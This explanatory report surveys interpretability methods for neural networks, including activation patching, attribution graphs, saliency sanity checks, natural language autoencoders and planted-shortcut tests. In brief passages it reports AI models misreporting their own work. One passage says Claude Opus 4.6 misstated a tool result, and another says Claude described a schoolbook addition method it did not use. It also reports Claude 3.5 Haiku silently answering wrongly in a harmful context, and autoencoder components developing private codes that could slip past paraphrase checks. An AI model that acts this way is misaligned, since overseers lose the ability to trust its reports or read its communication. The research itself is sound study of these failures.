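Language models pick up arithmetic from ordinary text, and they are far too large to read weight by weight. Researchers first have to find the parts that matter. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this in four models with activation patching, which moves activations from one run of a model into another:

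1. Choose a prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "226 − 68 =" (158), and a second prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =" (38).
2. Run the model on the second prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the first prompt, but give one component its stored activation from the second.
4. Measure how far the model's answer moves from 158 towards 38. Restore the component and repeat with the next one.

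Let $r$ be the right answer to the first prompt and $r'$ the answer to the second. If $P$ is a probability before patching and $P^*$ the same probability afterwards, the effect of a component is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

If patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the two terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5. Both terms measure relative change, so a small change in a tiny probability can dominate the effect. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes the first term 9, even though the model would still almost never output 38.

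In Llama3-8B, the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied most closely, only a few attention heads mattered for arithmetic. Attention heads are parts of an attention layer that copy information from one position in the text to another, and these few brought the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the middle and late layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit retained 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

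Patching had shown where the model does arithmetic but not how. Nikankin and colleagues therefore plotted the activations of individual neurons for every pair of numbers. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers, and most followed a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others were active when, for example, the first number was even. No single neuron worked out the answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and a third neuron with a narrower range can single out one of them. The researchers call this collection of partial rules a "bag of heuristics".

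The researchers tested this interpretation by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on sums to which the heuristic applied, and generally fell less on other sums, which is good evidence that the model uses these neurons. The interpretation is much worse at predicting the model's errors. The 50 wrongly answered sums they examined had more applicable heuristics, on average, than 50 correctly answered ones, although the researchers had expected that the model might fail on sums with too few. The heuristics' combined support for the right answer was only slightly weaker on the failures. Knowing the bracket checker's rule was enough to identify an input on which it fails, but knowing Llama's heuristics is not, because whether it answers a sum correctly depends on the exact strength of many small contributions.

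The result may also depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. All four models represent each number, up to some limit, as a single token, so their input doesn't split these numbers into the separate digits used in school addition.

### Attribution graphs

Activation patching measures one component at a time, while an attribution graph maps the whole chain of steps behind one output. The graph's points are features, and its arrows show how they affect each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that Anthropic uses.

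They first train a more readable substitute for the model's neurons, called a *transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a layer of neurons will put out from what goes in, instead of rebuilding the same activations. In their cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

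Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the features' activations, $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the neurons, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.

The substitute for a small 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers correct for the mismatch by adding back the difference between the two models as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each position draws from each earlier one. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

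With those parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 contributes 3 to the next feature. If another feature contributes −1, the total is 2. The full graph shows each contribution as an arrow between two points. It can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes the weakest parts. The usual setting cuts the number of points about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

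In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed a two-step path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the two-step path predicts.

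For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the result, going from "about 36 plus about 60" to "near 92". The other computed only the last digit, going from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Combining the two results gave 95.

The step in the middle, which works like an entry in an addition table, has a mathematical reason. A feature's input is one number for the first operand plus one for the second. If $f(a, b)$ is that sum, then

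$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature that detected "the sum is 5" in one step would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step to get from the two numbers to a property of their sum.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing the features for "ends in 6". The model then confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same pattern would have given 92. The experiments support the separation into two paths better than they support any exact account of the last digit.

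When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the original answer contains no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to report which rule it follows. The mismatch is harmless in a sum, but more serious when a model misreports the result of a tool, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in a case described in "Failures found in real systems".

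The last-digit feature was also active in text with no visible sum. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This use of addition would have been hard to guess from the model's outputs alone.

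### What a graph omits

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". It leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

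Error nodes are another gap, since nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When a request to write malware contained scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something has switched a feature off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about a person, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive.

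Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a method from July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, that addresses the attention patterns. An attention head compares the current position with each earlier one and gives each a score. That score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, M_{ij}\, k_j$$

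The $q_i$ are features at the current position, the $k_j$ are features at the earlier one, and the head's weights determine $M_{ij}$. If $M_{ij}$ is negative, the pair reduces attention.

In November 2025 Anthropic used such pairs to explain a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. The model gave wrong answers instead of refusing, with no sign that anything was amiss.

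The model's accuracy fell in the harmful context because of a feature that is normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93 percent of cases, which suggests that the context had not changed which answer the model internally treated as true. The attention heads often attended to the wrong option, which ruled out the possibility that they picked the right answer and a later layer reversed it.

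It interacted with features that detect harmful phrases, which lowered the attention to the options until both got similar amounts. It hardly interacted with the correct-answer features, though the researchers had expected it to act against them. The accuracy of 48.1 percent fits this finding, since guessing would give about the same score and deliberately choosing wrong answers would give a score near zero.

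This explanation is incomplete. If harm detection lowers attention to the correct option, suppressing harm detection on that option should restore the right answer, but it did not do so consistently. Amplifying it on the wrong option restored accuracy only to 81 percent. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model scored 100 percent even with the harmful statements, so that training either created the mechanism or activated it. Anthropic presents all of this as preliminary.

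### Testing for a rule without tracing a circuit

Another way to check whether a network has learned a particular rule is to train it briefly on a new task that the rule would make easy. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained over 99.99 percent of the variance in the planets' positions. The simulated orbits follow Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict the force.

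The fine-tuned network predicted forces badly. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different laws, all nonsense, including one proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$. For a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the search found the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues could run this test without interpreting any neurons, but they had to specify which rule to test for, and a negative result doesn't show what the network does instead. They made some progress on that question with the board game Othello. A network trained on legal moves and then fine-tuned to reproduce the board often got the board wrong, but its wrong boards frequently allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The network had apparently learned only as much about the board as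 it needed to predict legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the orbit model and found a likely reason for its failure. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which were neighbours. It had learned only a rough map of space, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to compute gravity.

Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on plain coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. Probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from a 100-position network ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). From a two-position network, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The researchers conclude that the 100-position network continues an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler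 did, and the two-position network computes forces, as Newton did. Probes alone can't establish that the networks use these quantities.

But if something knocked a planet off course halfway through, a network that fits one ellipse to the whole history should go wrong, while one that computes forces from the latest positions should soon recover. Liu and colleagues speculate that failures of this general kind would occur in unfamiliar cases. The ellipse network was more accurate on ordinary orbits, so it would do better on the usual test.

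### Reading a whole model

The formula for the bracket checker covers every possible string, which is why it could predict a failure on an untested one, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, and that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that an audit using this method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety.

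A developer would rather read the connections between features directly, because those are the same for every input, but many of them are accidental. In the earlier example of three features packed into two neurons, the directions (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) overlap. Anything that reads the first feature therefore also receives −0.5 whenever the second is active, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers call such connections *interference weights*. According to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), Anthropic turned to graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid them.

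In August 2026 Turner and colleagues wrote out every direct connection between the tokens, positions, features and outputs of a single-layer language model, which turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" was to "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Other connections nearly always outweigh this one, and when it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse. Someone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

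To filter out such connections, the researchers estimated how much each connection changes the model's output. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training, but still left about 100 million connections. They also sampled connections and measured whether each one improved the model's predictions, and nearly half did so on average. They estimated that preserving 90 percent of the total benefit would take 2.43 percent of the connections, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would help much, and think researchers will need to find a different set of features that can express the same computation with fewer connections.

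## Whether an explanation is faithful to the system

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the system uses, and *plausible* if it looks sensible to the person reading it. It can be one without the other. Suppose a network labels every photograph that contains grass as "cow". A heatmap that highlights the cow would be plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap that highlights the grass would be faithful, but a developer might dismiss it as a fault in the method. Developers who choose an inspection method because its heatmaps look right may therefore choose one that hides wrong rules.

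Faithfulness is hard to measure because usually nobody knows which features a network uses, so there is no right answer to check an explanation against. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by constructing cases in which they know that certain explanations must be wrong.

### Heatmaps that survive the loss of learning

The best-known test of this kind erases what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of an image network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. After each step, they made new heatmaps of the same photographs and compared them with the trained network's heatmaps. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so if the original heatmaps showed what the network had learned, the final ones should look different.

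Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, which passes the output's slope back through the layers and drops negative values, hardly changed until the random weights reached the lowest layers. These heatmaps often show an animal's outline in fine detail, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has learned nothing, produces similar pictures. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also kept some of the object's outline, because both methods multiply gradients by the pixels' values.

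Later work found problems with the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of pictures may explain part of the result. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both be brightest on the object, because there is little else to react to. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) adds that randomizing the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged. A large activation still tends to have a large effect through random weights, so even a faithful heatmap should keep part of its pattern. The paper also shows that uninformative, noise-like heatmaps do well on the test. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a method is faithful. Failing is stronger evidence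 that it is not, provided the picture gave the random network something else to highlight.

### What an attribution score cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a feature's score alone lets someone infer about the effect of changing that feature. Their theorems cover every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

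Suppose a bank's model adds up separate terms for an applicant's savings, age and income. Let $x$ be the savings, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant has 1. Linearity means that the score for savings depends only on the savings term $f$, and completeness then forces it to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are four possible savings terms, all of which are 0 at the baseline:

| Savings term | Attribution | Value at 0.9 | Value at 1 | Value at 1.1 |
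|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to $x$ | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$, then stays flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$, then falls | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Savings get the same attribution in the top three rows, but saving a little more would help one applicant, make no difference to another and hurt the third. The attribution is zero in the last row, although the model responds to any small change in savings.

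The main theorem says that this happens in general. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near its current value. For each, there is a model that responds in that way, and both models give the feature the same score. Let a test's sensitivity be the lowest rate, over all the models in question, at which it detects a response that is there, and its specificity the lowest rate at which it correctly reports that the response is absent. Any test that reads only the scores then satisfies

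$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any response of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

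This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction for the effect at $x = 1$ in between a quarter and a half of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing on almost all the datasets, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features the output was most sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

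The image result is less damaging to heatmaps than it sounds, because the experiments changed one pixel at a time, usually by up to a tenth of its range, and hardly anyone reads a heatmap to learn about one pixel. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test whether a bright region, such as the horse classifier's source tag, matters. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring features in groups can avoid that problem.

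If the model is linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly. The plain gradient is also accurate for a small enough change. In the bank example, the attribution correctly shows what would happen if the applicant's savings fell all the way to the baseline, but this would not hold if features interacted, as grass and shape did in the earlier cow score.

A developer can also skip attribution and run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the features do, and the developer wants to know whether a 5 percent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 percent. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, each random trial has at least a 40 percent chance of revealing such an effect, so five trials have at least a 92 percent chance. For ten features at once, the chance per trial drops to $0.4^{10}$, about one in 10,000, and the developer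 needs roughly 20,000 trials.

### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the pictures, because it checked a great many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem, and collects cases in which researchers obtained convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The cases include heatmaps, probes, features from sparse autoencoders, and circuits.

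The paper proposes comparing every result with results from randomised networks. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ copies of the network with random weights and counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the trained one. The probability of such a good score if the training had made no difference is at most about

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The check therefore need not take much compute.

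The paper tries this on probes. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive, but no layer did reliably better than 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did reliably better than the randomised copies. In a third experiment, probes predicted where places are from the representations of their names in the small language model Pythia-160M. The word vectors at the input already explained about 45 percent of the variation, and adding random layers lowered this to about 38 percent. The last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

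These probes correctly detected sentiment in the activations, because the words of a film review carry its sentiment and random layers pass much of it on. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the network had learned to work out the sentiment. The salmon is a slightly unfair comparison because the fish, unlike the activations, contained no signal to detect.

Random copies rule out only one kind of error. The paper's larger worry is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. It therefore treats an explanation as a statistical estimate: a simplified model $e$ that predicts the answers to a range of questions about the network, such as what the output would be if someone set a certain activation to zero. Its error is

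$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q^*, S_e(q))\big]$$

where $q$ is a question, $q^*$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. If several explanations have the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them.

Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal points, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. These circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest one doesn't help choose between them. As with the earlier rule that took the maximum of two features, switching on each point separately shows which circuit is right. If only A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting only B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit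 with both.

This example works because we know which interventions to try. In a large network, finding them is the hard part, and the paper states that it has no general solution. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. Much of the search for unsuspected errors is exploratory.

### Explanations that follow the output

An attribution can also go wrong by favouring any feature that accompanies the answer, whether or not the network uses it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this *explanatory inversion*. They test for it by adding a misleading feature only after training. In one task, they put a bright pixel in the top left corner of every image labelled 1. The network had never learned from this pixel, so a faithful attribution should give it no credit. But several common methods,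 including LIME and SHAP, shifted credit towards such features.

Tan and colleagues summarise the problem in an inversion score:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1 - F)^2}{2}}$$

$F$ measures how well the attributions match the effect of masking each feature. $R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when someone alters that feature. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst.

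This number does not deserve much weight. For a model that outputs $2x$, the correct attribution is also $2x$. The two always change together, so $R$ is 1 and the score is at least 0.71, even though the explanation is perfect. The test with the added pixel is more convincing, but it assumes that the network ignores the pixel. A network that has never been given an image with a bright dot in the corner may well react to the dot, and the attribution would then be right to give it some credit.

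Their remedy changes each feature slightly without altering the prediction and reduces the credit given to features whose attributions are unstable. It lowers inversion by an average of 1.8 percent on their artificial data, which is too little to matter much in practice.

### False statements by natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in fluent English, so their explanations are unusually plausible. Some of their mistakes are easy to check. The verbalizer, which writes the explanations, never sees the text that produced an activation, but anyone can compare its claims about that text with the text itself. Researchers call its false claims *confabulations*.

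In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split the explanations into single claims and check the source text for support for each one. They also had a language model answer questions about the text, such as its topic or sentiment, using only the explanation.

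| Model under study | Questions answered correctly (percent) | Claims without support or contradicted by the text (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 |

An explanation can be useful even if most of its claims have no support. In one case from an autoencoder for Qwen, the text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but the three names it included were all wrong.

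The percentages probably overstate how many claims are false, because they include claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. The verbalizer starts its training on lists of what a model would use to predict the next words, so a correct guess about what the model expects next could be counted as unsupported.

It is also unclear whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as they trained their autoencoders for Claude. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They reduced it by rewarding the verbalizer for explanations that help a second model remove noise from an activation. For Gemma-3-12B, 60.8 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted with this reward, compared with 77.8 percent with the usual reward.

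Neither reward requires the claims to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, the nickname "Tiny" can identify a very large man to people who know him.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on single claims by changing 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction detectably worse. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation did encode a topic, the test recovered that topic only 28 percent of the time. Even if the true figure is several times higher, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a particular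 name or date is right.

In a separate experiment with artificial stories, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five ordinary training runs. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". A reconstructor trained separately could not use these false words, which exposed the code. Paraphrasing or translating the explanations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, might miss such a code, since the French word for "mirror" would carry the same message. Nobody has shown that the large autoencoders contain such codes.

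Some signs help identify the reliable claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are true more often than claims about its details. An explanation of a passage on a royal dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions, but it will usually be right about the dynasty. Claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

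These signs come from claims about the text. Auditors care most about claims of what the model is planning or suspects, but there is no text to check those against, so it is unknown whether the signs hold equally well for them.

Training can also reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to judge the checkable claims during the last 50 training steps, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

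### Confirming an explanation by intervention

A common reply to these problems is to treat every explanation as a guess and test it by changing the system or its input. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe this as the standard of faithfulness in mechanistic interpretability, where interventions must verify that the features a method highlights are causally linked to the behaviour. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the source tag onto a photograph of a car, and the system's answer changed to "horse". That result is evidence that the system uses the tag, whether a heatmap or a lucky guess suggested the edit.

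Under this reply, an inspection method only has to be faithful often enough to make its suggestions worth checking. But intervention can only reject false suggestions. If a heatmap fails to highlight a tag that the network uses, nobody will think to cut the tag out.

Intervening on a component can also leave it unclear what the component detects. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish word "el". Switching the neuron off changes the output, so the model uses it, but the neuron might detect either doctors or men. The model is biased if the neuron detects doctors, but works as intended if it detects men. Only sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs can distinguish these possibilities. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for explanations that can be refuted,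 hold on new kinds of input and predict failures.

Tests on real models often succeed only partly. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the autoencoder's explanation suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to be about a mouse and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some verses were odd. This supports the claim that the model planned its rhyme, but it doesn't show that the explanation captured the whole plan or that one activation held all of it.

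### Models whose rule people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. A simple rule that agrees with a model in 90 percent of cases misdescribes the other 10 percent, and its readers can't tell which cases those are. For decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment, Rudin wants developers to use models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

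An additive model is one such design. It gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

To predict a probability, the model converts the score with $1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$. If the constant $\beta_0$ is −2, a patient's age adds 1.5 and blood pressure adds 0.5, the score is 0 and the predicted risk is 50 percent. A developer can draw each function as a curve, and the curves are the whole model, so they are faithful by construction. All four savings terms in the bank example could belong to models of this kind. Their attributions did not show the differences between them, but anyone who saw the four curves could easily tell them apart. Doctors found a wrong rule in a pneumonia model by reading its curves, as "Telling a wrong rule from a surprising correct one" describes.

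Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, at least for tables of meaningful features. In one example, a rule of a few lines that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used. If a readable model is as accurate, there is little reason to use an opaque one and risk an unfaithful explanation.

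The argument is much weaker for language, where no additive model comes close to doing what a large language model does. Suppose an additive model classifies reviews by giving each word a fixed number of points, with a total above zero meaning praise. "Good" must score above zero and "bad" below. For "not good" to count as criticism, "not" has to subtract more than "good" adds. But then "not bad" scores even lower than "not good", when it should count as praise. Adding a term for every pair of words would fix this example, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and the meaning of a sentence often depends on many more than two words.

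Some designs keep the network and make only part of it readable. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, and then computes its answer from them. Lee and colleagues note that such concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks. Dingeto trained a small language model so that a simple probe could always read certain chosen content from its activations. When an adversary rewrote the explanations to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high, a probe on this model still separated true claims from false ones with a score of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on an ordinary version of the model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But developers have to choose the content before training, so the method doesn't protect against wrong rules that nobody anticipated.

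## Whether inspection finds errors nobody suspected

Heatmaps revealed at least two wrong rules that nobody had been looking for: recognising horses by the source tag on their pictures, and recognising aeroplanes by the smooth padding around them. Inspection can therefore find unsuspected errors, but these cases don't show how often it does, because nobody knows how many other wrong rules the same heatmaps failed to reveal.

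Finding an unknown shortcut is a different task from confirming a suspected one. A developer who suspects that the network relies on the source tag can pick out pictures that have it, check the tag's corner of the heatmap, and paste the tag onto other pictures. Without a suspicion, the developer can only ask whether the network uses anything it shouldn't, and has no particular picture or feature to start with.

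Measuring how well a method confirms a suspected error is easy. Researchers train some models that use a known shortcut, such as a tag, and some that don't, then count how often the method tells them apart. To measure how well a method finds unsuspected errors, they must also hide the planted shortcut from the people searching for it. Researchers can only plant shortcuts they have thought of, so the test can't include ones that nobody anticipated.

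The list of right answers may also be incomplete, because a model can learn a second shortcut that nobody planted. Delzer and Bender faced this problem when they tested Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps. In one dataset of tissue slides, the intended shortcut was a difference in colour between two hospitals. SpRAy instead grouped some slides by a black bar across the picture, which happened to appear only on healthy tissue. In portraits sorted by hair colour, where the intended shortcut was gender, it often grouped the pictures by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted both results as failures, but in either case SpRAy may have found a real shortcut. They had no labels for the bar or the background, so they did not test whether the classifiers used them.

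### Planted artefacts in X-rays and dog photographs

Julius Adebayo, who had led the tests of heatmaps on networks with random weights, later tested directly whether inspection finds errors nobody suspected. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers added an artefact, either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, to the training pictures of one class.

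To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they took clean pictures that it placed in other classes, added the artefact, and measured how many moved to the artefact's class $c$:

$$S = P\big(f(x + \text{artefact}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

If 90 of 100 such pictures switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag appears, $S$ is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if $S$ was above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

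They then tried three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The second was concept activation vectors. The third ranks training pictures by their influence, meaning how much the loss on a test picture would change if a given training picture had more weight in training.

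For heatmaps, the researchers used an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for hand X-rays, with guided backpropagation (GBP) listed separately because its results differ from those of the other three methods:

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Tag, GBP | Blur | Blur, GBP |
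|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on pictures with the artefact, and a map of the artefact alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on clean pictures | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
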